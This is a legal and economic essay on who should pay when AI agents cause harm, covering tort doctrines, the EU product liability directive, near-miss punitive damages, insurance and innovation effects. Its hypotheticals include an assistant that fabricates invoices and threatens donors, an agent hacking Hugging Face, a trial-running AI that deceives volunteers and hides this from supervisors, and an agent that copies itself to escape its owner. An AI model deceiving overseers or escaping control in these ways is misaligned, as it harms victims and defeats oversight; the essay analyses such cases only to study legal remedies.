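Employers' liability is the only one of these rules that clearly covers lost money. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith* (1912), a clerk at an English law firm tricked a client into signing over her property and kept the proceeds. The firm didn't know about the fraud or gain from it, but the House of Lords made it pay. An employer chooses the staff, profits from their work and can insure against their wrongdoing, while the client often has no way to tell an honest clerk from a dishonest one.

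If a clerk at the fundraising company had sent the false invoices, the company would very probably have to repay the donors in both version A and version B. This would be true however carefully the company had supervised the clerk, and even if no one had ever committed such a fraud before. Replacing the clerk with software removes this liability, because the rule applies only when an employee has committed a civil wrong, and American agency law treats a program as a tool.

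The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, written soon after the Hugging Face attack, proposes to close this gap. Whoever deploys an AI system would be liable for what it does as if they had done it themselves. Where the law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it. The proposal includes criminal liability, which several commenters objected to. One wrote that an owner should pay the medical bills when a dog bites someone, but that the law should not treat the owner as having bitten the victim.

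Another commenter objected that an AI system is a machine and that strict liability does not apply to malfunctioning machines. The reply was that a tractor used to plant seeds does not break into a neighbour's shed to steal some. This is a good answer on the question of payment, because an agent with a broad task and access to other people's money creates much the same danger as an employee, and the victim needs the same protection.

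However, employers pay only for wrongs that are closely enough connected to the job. In *Bushey*, an American case from 1968, a drunken sailor returning to his ship opened the valves of a dry dock, and the dock partly sank. The court held his employer, the government, liable even though he was not trying to help it, because damage by returning crews was a characteristic risk of running a ship. By that standard, a break-in is a characteristic risk of running hacking tests, and false bills are a characteristic risk of automated fundraising.

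Congress is considering a narrower rule. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy unveiled on 1 October. The bill would make the companies behind AI agents liable when the agents hack into other people's systems. It would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but apparently not false invoices.

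### Defective products in the United States

In 1944 the California Supreme Court decided the case of a waitress who had sued after a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in her hand. One of the judges, Roger Traynor, argued that the manufacturer should pay even if it had not been negligent. He reasoned that the manufacturer could anticipate some dangers that the public could not, and could insure itself and spread the cost among its customers through its prices. California adopted this rule in 1963, and most other states followed.

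The rule is strictest for a manufacturing defect, such as one cracked bottle in a million good ones. For a design defect, courts in most states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is close to asking whether the maker was negligent. Every copy of the fundraising assistant has the same weights, so a court would probably treat its behaviour as a design defect. The company would then have a good defence in both version A and version B.

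Victims in California can also argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Ordinary consumers do not expect a fundraising assistant to threaten people who owe nothing, so the man who had the heart attack might win even in version A, unless the court decided the question was too technical to settle by ordinary expectations.

Product liability applies only if the assistant is a product, and courts have often refused to apply it to information. In 1991 a federal appeal court rejected a claim by two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia, reasoning that the ideas in a book are not a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeal court held that a program for assessing the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law.

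In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida reached the opposite result in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, allowing most of Megan Garcia's claims to go ahead. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the conversations.

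That distinction would help a victim of the fundraising assistant. A company that let it send bills without checking them against the list of pledges made a design choice, whatever the bills contained. But *Garcia* was an early ruling by one trial judge, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. Other families have made similar claims. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in California for defective design and inadequate warnings, among other things.

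The donors who lost only money would gain little from any of this, because American courts generally do not award damages for purely financial loss in product liability cases.

### The European Union's new rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) settles the question that *Garcia* left open by counting software as a product (Article 4). According to the preamble, this applies whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity.

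Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must take into account any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. The fundraising assistant's weights stay fixed, so its maker might argue that it does not learn in this sense. But the preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". A preamble only guides interpretation, but this passage clearly rejects the argument that the system chose the harm by itself.

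One defence under Article 11 normally lets a manufacturer avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. The manufacturer loses that defence if the cause was software within its control, including updates or a lack of the updates needed for safety. It keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. Most AI companies can do so for years, so they could rarely use this defence.

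The other defence applies if the manufacturer proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew. If the company still controls the product after release, research published during that time may also count against it.

This is hard to prove. In version A nobody had seen an AI do anything of the kind, but perhaps nobody had looked. If a test with a simulated inbox and a few articles about fraud would have revealed the problem, it was discoverable, and the company would have to pay the man with the heart attack. Emergent misalignment surprised the researchers who discovered it, but they found it by fine-tuning an existing model. The defence would be much stronger if existing methods could not have revealed the defect.

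Version B is worse for the company. In 2001 an English court applied the previous directive to blood that had infected patients with hepatitis C. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test for it. The court still rejected the defence, because the risk was known. On that reasoning, a company that knew AI systems sometimes turn to dishonest means would have to pay however careful it had been.

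Member states may also exclude the defence, either by keeping an existing rule or by introducing a new one for particular types of product. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow the defence under the previous directive.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, without explaining how the AI system works internally.

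### Who can claim in Europe

Only human beings can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face could not. Compensation covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. The man with the heart attack could recover his medical costs and lost income. Compensation also covers property damage and data loss, with exceptions for professional use. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the donors would get nothing for the false invoices they had paid.

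ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same conclusion for businesses that sell agents under their own brand. They will be liable for harm to people even if they were not at fault, but not for lost money. The bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Article 15 forbids contracts that limit liability for harm the directive does cover.

The new rules originally applied to products marketed "after 9 December 2026". The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December, so the rules also cover products marketed on 9 December. The 1985 directive still governs older products, although an AI system that changes substantially through an update or continuous learning can count as new.

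Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December. Germany's parliament held its first reading of a bill on 4 March, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026), and the bill is due to take effect on the deadline. If a country misses the deadline, victims there normally cannot sue a private company under the directive until the country passes its law.

### The directive that Europe dropped

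The European Commission's abandoned proposal on proving causation was a separate AI Liability Directive, for claims that depended on fault under national law. It would also have let courts request evidence from AI companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* (2025). It would have covered businesses as well as individuals, and any kind of loss that national law compensates. The donors and Hugging Face could both have used it, but only against a company at fault, so it would not have helped anyone in version B.

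The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it did not expect governments to agree. The formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

The Hugging Face attack reopened the argument. OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the attack, and a manufacturer is not liable under the product directive if it has neither marketed a product nor put it into service in Europe. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, says several members of the European Parliament see a gap here, because people and businesses are not fully protected when AI companies run experiments that go wrong.

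Parliament debated the matter in October 2026. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new law that covers testing and development. The Socialists want the Commission to bring back the old proposal. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already provides a full set of rules. But the Act mainly sets out the precautions companies must take and lets regulators fine them. It does not give an injured person a right to damages.

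### Harm larger than the company

A duty to pay does little for victims if the company has no money. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026 after weak revenue and several lawsuits over the deaths of minors. An AI disaster could cost far more than any developer owns. A company that can pay at most $10 billion would lose the same amount in a $10 billion disaster as in a $1 trillion one.

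Weil's solution is to make companies pay for near misses. In one of Weil's examples, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, at $100,000 each, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

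0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

The method works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. If there are 500 near misses for every disaster, awards of $2 billion each add up to the full $1 trillion. If there are only ten, each award would have to be $100 billion, which few companies could pay.

American law would also have to change. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and a careful developer has shown neither. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the victims' actual loss, but the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the loss would be constitutional. A 1993 decision gives Weil a little support. The court upheld an award more than 500 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage.

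A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Weil admits that this is very hard, but replies that regulators have to make the same kind of guess before any system has failed. The scheme also relies on victims to sue. The attack on Hugging Face is probably the best-known near miss so far, but the company chose not to sue, so the scheme would have collected nothing from it.

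Companies might also learn to prevent near misses without making disasters less likely. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and proposes basing punitive damages mainly on how closely the smaller harm is connected to the larger risk, so that preventing the harm should also reduce the risk.

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer that could neither buy the insurance nor set aside enough money could not deploy the model. An advantage over punitive damages is that the company starts paying for the risk before anything goes wrong, but insurers also have limited funds.

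In the American nuclear industry, by contrast, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to buy insurance and caps what they owe beyond it. Weil rejects this model for AI because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe. A cap would leave the public bearing the worst risks and give developers less reason to reduce them. The EU directive forbids caps but lets member states set up funds for victims when the responsible company is insolvent.

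### Agents that nobody owns

The plaintiff also has to be able to find the defendant. California knew whom to sue over Hugging Face because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez imagines a harder case, in which an agent called Lucy opens a cryptocurrency wallet only it can use, rents a server and copies itself there. Nobody has yet documented a system like this, but Lopez thinks current technology would allow it.

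Better records would help in less extreme cases. In November 2026 the Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service, which is meant to let people trace an agent to whoever launched it, much as website registrations help identify a site's owner. But an agent may not register if it has escaped from its owner or if its owner wants to stay hidden.

But even Lucy would have a developer, because somebody trained the model it runs on. If Lucy rents access to a commercial model, the provider can cut it off and may have payment records. If Lucy runs on a copy of a freely available model, investigators may be able to identify the model but not the person who first set the agent running. Making the model's developer pay for everything strangers do with it would be much harsher than making an employer pay for what its staff do, since the developer neither chose the task nor profits from it.

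A fund like the registry Curtis Karnow proposed in 1996 might serve victims of such an agent better than a lawsuit would. Taxpayers or developers in general would have to fund it. Careful developers would then pay for harm done by other people's agents, much as insured drivers in many countries help pay for accidents involving uninsured ones.

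## Would liability discourage the building of advanced AI?

Making careful developers pay for harm raises the cost of building AI, so some may build less of it. This worry applies regardless of who did wrong. Economists have studied it for decades in other industries, but there is little direct evidence about AI.

### The case for protecting developers

A developer receives only part of the benefit its system produces. The company behind the fundraising assistant earns a fee, but most of the benefit goes to the hospitals and their patients. If a court makes the company pay for all the harm, the company will weigh all of that harm against only its own share of the benefit, and may drop a project that does much more good than harm.

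Developers may keep a very small share of the value their AI creates. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, while consumers got nearly all the rest.

Strict liability also holds careful firms liable along with careless ones. Slabe argues that strict criminal liability would, for this reason, deter work that society wants. Transporting nuclear waste serves a single purpose, so society loses little if some firms give it up. AI has far more uses, so society could lose much more if its developers were deterred.

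Courts may be harder on new technology than on old. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) describes an experiment in which judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. After an accident, people also tend to think that somebody should have foreseen it.

Kingston reports a similar argument about self-driving cars. American settlements over a product's faulty design are typically almost ten times as high as settlements over human negligence. At that ratio, cars that crashed half as often as human drivers could still cost their maker about five times what the drivers would have paid.

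Small firms may be the first to stop building advanced AI. A large company can spread the cost of a lawsuit over millions of customers, but one big claim could close a start-up. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, earn nothing from most copies and cannot switch them off. If these developers give up, the largest companies will have fewer competitors.

Finally, developers may move their work abroad. A country with strict rules would then lose jobs and tax revenue but still face much of the danger, because an agent running on a foreign server can attack computers anywhere.

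### Care and activity

Shavell's distinction between the level of care and the level of activity helps show when this argument is right. Weil draws on the same distinction in complaining that courts ask how carefully someone drove but not whether the trip was worth the risk. For an AI developer, care includes testing and monitoring, while activity includes whether to build the system at all and how many jobs to give it.

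Under a negligence rule, a careful developer has no financial reason to consider the harm that care can't prevent when deciding whether to build an AI. Strict liability gives the developer a reason, but it leads to the right decision only if the developer also collects the AI's benefits.

Suppose a project earns its developer $100 million and gives other people benefits worth $200 million. Even with all reasonable care, it causes expected harm of $150 million. Society gains $150 million overall, but under strict liability the developer would lose $50 million, so it would abandon the project.

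If the harm is $400 million instead, the project leaves society $100 million worse off. Strict liability stops the project, but a negligence rule lets it proceed, because the careful developer keeps its $100 million and other people bear the harm.

The result also depends on how much of the benefit the developer receives. If the harm is $150 million and the developer earns $200 million of the original $300 million benefit, it still makes $50 million after paying for the harm, so strict liability does not stop it from building the AI.

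| Project (all figures in $ million) | Developer earns | Others gain | Harm | Society's net gain | Under strict liability | Under negligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate harm | 100 | 200 | 150 | 150 | Stops | Goes ahead |
| Severe harm | 100 | 200 | 400 | −100 | Stops | Goes ahead |
| Moderate harm, higher earnings | 200 | 100 | 150 | 150 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

In general, let *b* be what the developer earns, *s* the benefit to other people, and *h* the expected harm after reasonable care. The project is worth having if *h* is less than *b* + *s*, but under strict liability the developer goes ahead only if *h* is less than *b*. Strict liability therefore stops a worthwhile project when

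*b* < *h* < *b* + *s*

If a project earns its developer 100 and produces 200 in other benefits, liability would discourage a project worth building only when the harm is between 100 and 300. If the harm is below 100, the developer still profits after paying for it and goes ahead. If the harm is above 300, it exceeds the total benefits and the project should stop.

Nordhaus's estimate suggests that this range could be wide for AI, since *s* may be many times larger than *b*. But *h* may also be very large, and nobody can measure it well. Someone who expects AI to be powerful enough to transform medicine and science can hardly assume that it will do only modest harm.

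Even within the range, removing liability is not the only remedy. A government could pay the developer of the moderate-harm project a $60 million subsidy for the project's benefits to other people. The developer would then receive $160 million and pay $150 million for the harm, so it would go ahead, and it would still save money by preventing harm.

A liability shield is also a kind of subsidy, but its value to the developer equals the harm the developer doesn't have to pay for. It would be worth $150 million to the moderate-harm project and $400 million to the severe-harm project. This seems a poor way to reward useful work, because it gives the most help to developers of the most dangerous systems.

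### Evidence from other industries

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared what large American manufacturers paid for liability insurance in the mid-1980s with how much research they did relative to their size. At average liability costs, liability raised research relative to firm size by 15%. The effect was positive at low to moderate costs and negative only at very high ones.

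One explanation is that companies did research to make their products safer and so avoid lawsuits. But the data compare different firms over just a few years, so they are weak evidence of cause and effect. Firms with complicated new products might do more research and also pay more for insurance.

In *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, Rose-Ackerman (1994) called the evidence inconclusive and warned against relying on anecdotes. Research had found, for example, that only one in ten injuries from medical malpractice led to a lawsuit, though people often told stories about lawsuits frightening doctors.

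Between 1985 and 2005, some American states capped the damages that injured patients could receive for pain and suffering. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that patents for medical instruments fell by about 14% in those states, whereas they should have increased if liability discourages innovation.

The likely reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits want equipment that makes mistakes less likely, and a cap on damages reduces that demand. Patents fell most in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments did not fall, so a general decline in those states is a less likely explanation.

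The caps protected doctors, who use the instruments, and not the companies that make them. In the fundraising case, the hospital is like the doctor. If the hospital is liable for false invoices, it will prefer an assistant that checks each bill against the list of pledges, and developers will have a reason to build one. So this study is more relevant to liability for an AI system's users than for its developers.

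The strongest evidence on the other side comes from medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after unexpected problems with its product. Many patients then sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied the plastic. Makers of other implants had done nothing wrong, but their suppliers feared similar lawsuits and began to withdraw from the market.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. It excluded jaw and breast implants, the focus of the lawsuits. Patents for the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. American firms were affected more than foreign ones, which had better access to foreign suppliers.

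The suppliers' own polymer patenting did not fall, because implants were a small part of their business. DuPont could stop selling to implant makers without losing much, but they needed its plastic. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, though they did not subtract the benefit of fewer product failures. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or producing the implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

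Galasso and Luo point out that something similar could happen with AI. Many start-ups build their services on a general-purpose model from another company. If medical uses bring that company little income but large liability claims, it may forbid those uses, which would leave the medical start-ups with nothing to sell.

But a model developer is more like Vitek, which designed the implant, than DuPont, which supplied plastic for it. The fundraising company, for example, trained the assistant that sent the invoices. A company that makes chips or rents out computers is more like DuPont, and the implant study is a good reason not to make such companies liable for harm from everything their customers build.

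Galasso and Luo's 2024 study of medical devices covers lawsuits against the producers themselves, following 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020. While a large group of lawsuits was active, the sued firms were about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. Competitors in that category also slowed down, but by less.

The damage was limited, however. Other product categories did not suffer, the firms' patenting did not slow, and new products returned soon after the lawsuits ended. Devices firms introduced during or after the lawsuits were also safer than earlier ones.

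That is fairly reassuring for the device industry, but these lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. A seven-year slowdown would be much more serious for AI, where a model can be out of date within months. But AI companies can change a product faster than a heart valve maker can, so they might not have to wait for the lawsuits to end.

Taken together, the studies do not support the claim that liability generally discourages innovation. Moderate liability seems to encourage research into safer products. Liability discourages innovation when its costs are very high, or when they fall on a supplier that earns little from the risky use.

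### Vaccines

Congress has sometimes decided that an industry needed protection from lawsuits. In the early 1980s, parents increasingly sued the makers of a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, claiming that it had disabled their children. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), there were nine such suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales, and when it had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

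The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 set up a fund for people injured by certain vaccines. A tax on each dose pays for it, and claimants do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. They must apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court held that the Act rules out claims over a vaccine's design altogether, although manufacturers can still be liable for bad batches.

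The fund has since paid more than $5 billion, and manufacturers have kept producing the vaccines. Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein, who found that three policies to increase the use of existing vaccines led to 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new ones. One of the policies was the 1986 Act, but the other two increased demand for vaccines, so the figure does not measure the effect of protection from lawsuits alone.

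Protection did not end safety improvements either. A whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects, which Japan had used since 1981, became available for American babies in 1996. Nobody can say whether the threat of lawsuits would have brought it sooner.

Vaccines closely match the moderate-harm project in the example. Vaccinating a child also protects other children, so much of the benefit goes to people who are not the manufacturer's customers. The harm is rare, and regulators examine each vaccine before doctors can use it.

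The fundraising assistant is much less like a vaccine. It may do a lot of good for patients, but no regulator approved it and nobody knows how often it will commit fraud. The donors would benefit most from a compensation fund like the one in the 1986 Act. A law that protected AI developers without creating such a fund would leave out the compensation that the Act paired with protection for manufacturers.

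### Nuclear power

In 1957, when the nuclear power industry had hardly begun, insurers would cover no more than $60 million per reactor, and companies were unwilling to build reactors while their liability was unlimited. The Price-Anderson Act made operators buy the available insurance, added up to $500 million of government cover, and capped total liability at the sum of the two.

The operators have since replaced the government as the second layer of coverage. Each site now carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $160 million for each of its reactors, which adds up to roughly $16 billion. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and no accident has yet reached the cap.

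American utilities built more than 100 reactors under the Act, which suggests that the cap helped start the industry. But they ordered none for about three decades after 1978, even though the cap remained in force. Limiting liability could not make up for high construction costs and weak demand.

AI developers have built a very large industry under ordinary liability law, without a liability cap, so the original reason for the Act does not apply to them. Weil's objection to a cap, that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, also still applies.

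The shared second layer is more promising. If OpenAI and Anthropic had to help pay for each other's disasters, each would have a reason to press the other to use its monitors. A shared fund could also pay for more harm than any single developer can afford, and it does not require a cap.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's filing for its planned sale of shares to the public gives some evidence of how a leading developer sees its legal risk. A company going public must tell investors about the risks it faces, and Anthropic's descriptions of them fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

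Some of the warnings concern agents that act on their own. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), customers and users could bring claims over what such agents do. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* adds that an agent might delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse. Anthropic's contracts limit its liability, but the company warned these limits may not be "enforceable or adequate". It also said courts have not settled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else.

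Regulators have not settled who would be liable. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea that AI agents "break loose" by themselves, and suggested that the developers or users who instruct them would be liable. But he also asked whether an innocent user should be liable for a result that nobody foresaw.

Anthropic's insurance may not be enough for a large claim. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that Anthropic has promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit.

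These warnings are weak evidence that liability discourages development. Companies have good reason to list every risk they can think of, since investors may sue over one they left out. More importantly, Anthropic still went ahead with a plan to spend $518 billion, according to Free Press Journal. Anthropic is based in California, where a ban on blaming the AI had by then been in force for most of a year. Trade groups had predicted that the ban would discourage investment.

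The $1.5 billion settlement is about 0.3% of the $518 billion the company expects to spend. In Weil's drug trial example, the $10 million in compensation would be about 0.002%, and the $2 billion in punitive damages about 0.4%. A company with that spending plan is unlikely to stop building AI over any one of these sums. Many such claims would be harder to bear, especially for a company that also reported a $42 billion loss.

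A $1 trillion disaster would cost almost twice as much as the plan, and probably more than Anthropic could pay. For the worst disasters, liability may discourage the largest developers too little.

### Insurance and small firms

The worry that liability would discourage small firms is much more convincing. A start-up cannot pay a large award from its own funds, so it depends on insurance, which is becoming harder to find. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that American insurers have had access to standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies since January 2026.

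By August there were 2,369 records of such exclusions in force, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). No insurer offered a replacement through the ordinary state-regulated market. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most policies do not mention AI, which leaves insurers and customers to argue after an accident about whether it is covered. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, as saying that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

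Insurers are adding these exclusions under existing law, which mostly requires proof of fault, so strict liability cannot be the cause. They probably find AI hard to price because they have few past claims to go on. Strict liability might worsen the shortage of coverage by adding claims, or it might help a little, since insurers would no longer have to guess what a jury would consider reasonable care.

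Congress could protect small developers by helping them buy insurance or letting them join a shared fund, without having to give OpenAI the same protection. But a small developer can also do great harm, and the donors lose the same amount whether the company that trained the assistant has ten employees or 10,000. An exemption based on size alone would leave the donors unprotected if that company were small.

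### Shields and safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it takes certain precautions. Several American bills offer some version of this to AI developers.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, deals with AI that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals use in their work. A developer that published specified information about its model, including its known weaknesses, would be immune from most civil claims over the model's errors, unless it had been reckless or deliberately done wrong. Professionals would remain responsible for how they used the model.

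This makes some sense when a doctor reads an AI system's suggestion and decides whether to follow it, but less when an agent acts before anyone has read its output. The bill would not protect the fundraising company in any case, because a fundraising office is not a professional adviser serving clients.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that private organisations approved by the state certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. How well this protected the public would depend on the certifiers, who might lower their standards to compete for customers.

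In Illinois, OpenAI backed a 2026 bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms". These include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion of property damage. The developer would have to publish safety reports. It would lose the protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not if it had only been careless.

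The Illinois threshold is hard to defend with the economic example. The larger the harm, the less likely the project was worth having, yet the bill would protect developers from liability only when the harm was very large. A company whose careless mistake injured ten people would have to pay, but it might owe nothing if the same mistake injured 1,000.

Publishing a report is also a fairly light requirement for immunity. Medical device makers must do much more. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2008, federal law has blocked many state lawsuits over devices that have passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review, and Galasso and Luo found that litigation over such devices fell after the ruling. No American agency reviews AI models in this way. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would require incident reports and independent audits, according to Slabe, but it would not grant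 immunity.

Any safe harbour for AI would also have to be updated as the technology changes. A list of precautions from 2024 would not have included tests for emergent misalignment, which researchers first described in 2025. Slabe's proposed defence avoids this problem because a court would decide whether the precautions were reasonable when the company took them. Developers would have less certainty, but they could not rely on an outdated list.

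### Liability as a reason to do safety work

Liability can stop some projects and make others safer. Viscusi explains in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that a company has a reason to make its products safer when it must pay damages equal to the harm it causes.

Strict liability stopped the moderate-harm project, but safety research could make it profitable for the developer. Suppose that $30 million of research would produce a new safeguard that reduces the expected harm from $150 million to $60 million. The developer would earn $100 million, spend $30 million on the research and pay $60 million for the remaining harm. It would make $10 million, so it would go ahead. Society would gain $210 million, compared with $150 million if the project were built without the safeguard.

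As Weil argues, a negligence rule gives the developer much less reason to do that research. This matters a good deal for AI because existing safeguards do not work very well.

The reply holds only if the research succeeds at a price the developer can afford and victims sue. Hugging Face did not sue, and many people who receive a false invoice will never find out that an AI system sent it.

### Discouraging the right projects

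The other reply is that strict liability is supposed to discourage the riskiest projects, so the developer's decision to stop in the severe-harm example is a success. Anyone who objects that a liability rule would prevent some AI systems from being built has to show that those systems would have done more good than harm.

A developer can also add safeguards to a system instead of abandoning it. The fundraising company could keep the assistant but require a person to approve every invoice, or limit which websites it reads. Hospitals would still get most of the benefit. OpenAI could have tested its models' hacking ability with monitors running, or with fewer agents at a time.

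Moving abroad would protect a developer less than the argument assumes. Courts often apply the law of the place where the harm happened, so a company that moved its laboratory abroad could still face claims from victims in California. To avoid those claims it would have to give up its customers there, and even that would not be enough if its AI agents attacked Californian computers. Victims may struggle to collect from a foreign company with no local property, but less so if the company wants to do business in the United States or Europe.

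Careless developers can also harm careful ones. According to Ortutay, Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would damage its own business. A careful developer may therefore gain from a rule that makes its competitors more careful, even if the rule also burdens it.

### A costly rule does not make anyone innocent

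Whether liability would discourage too many future projects is a separate question from whether the developers are innocent. Their innocence depends on what particular people knew and did before the harm happened. Evidence that lawsuits reduced the number of new implants, for example, does not show whether DuPont had been careless.

The cost of liability is not evidence that developers are innocent, because guilty developers would face it too. In version C, the company released an assistant that had invented invoices in the company's own tests. A large award might close the company and end a useful service for hospitals, but its managers would still have known about the fault. The loss to the hospitals might be a reason to reduce the award, or to let another company take over the assistant.

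A blameless company can often afford to pay for the harm its AI causes, so liability may not discourage it from building AI. The company in version B is hard to blame, but if its assistant earns more than the frauds cost, it might still build the assistant even if it had to repay the donors.

The discouragement argument therefore counts mainly against strict liability in versions A and B. It has little force in versions C and D, where a negligence rule already makes the company pay and a careful competitor owes nothing. Society can do without a developer that gives up because it cannot afford to fix known faults or respond to alarms.

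For versions A and B, Congress could copy the vaccine programme and pay the donors from a fund that developers finance. Its reasons could be that the assistant was useful and that lawsuits were driving companies out of the market, so it would not have to decide that the assistant was the wrongdoer.
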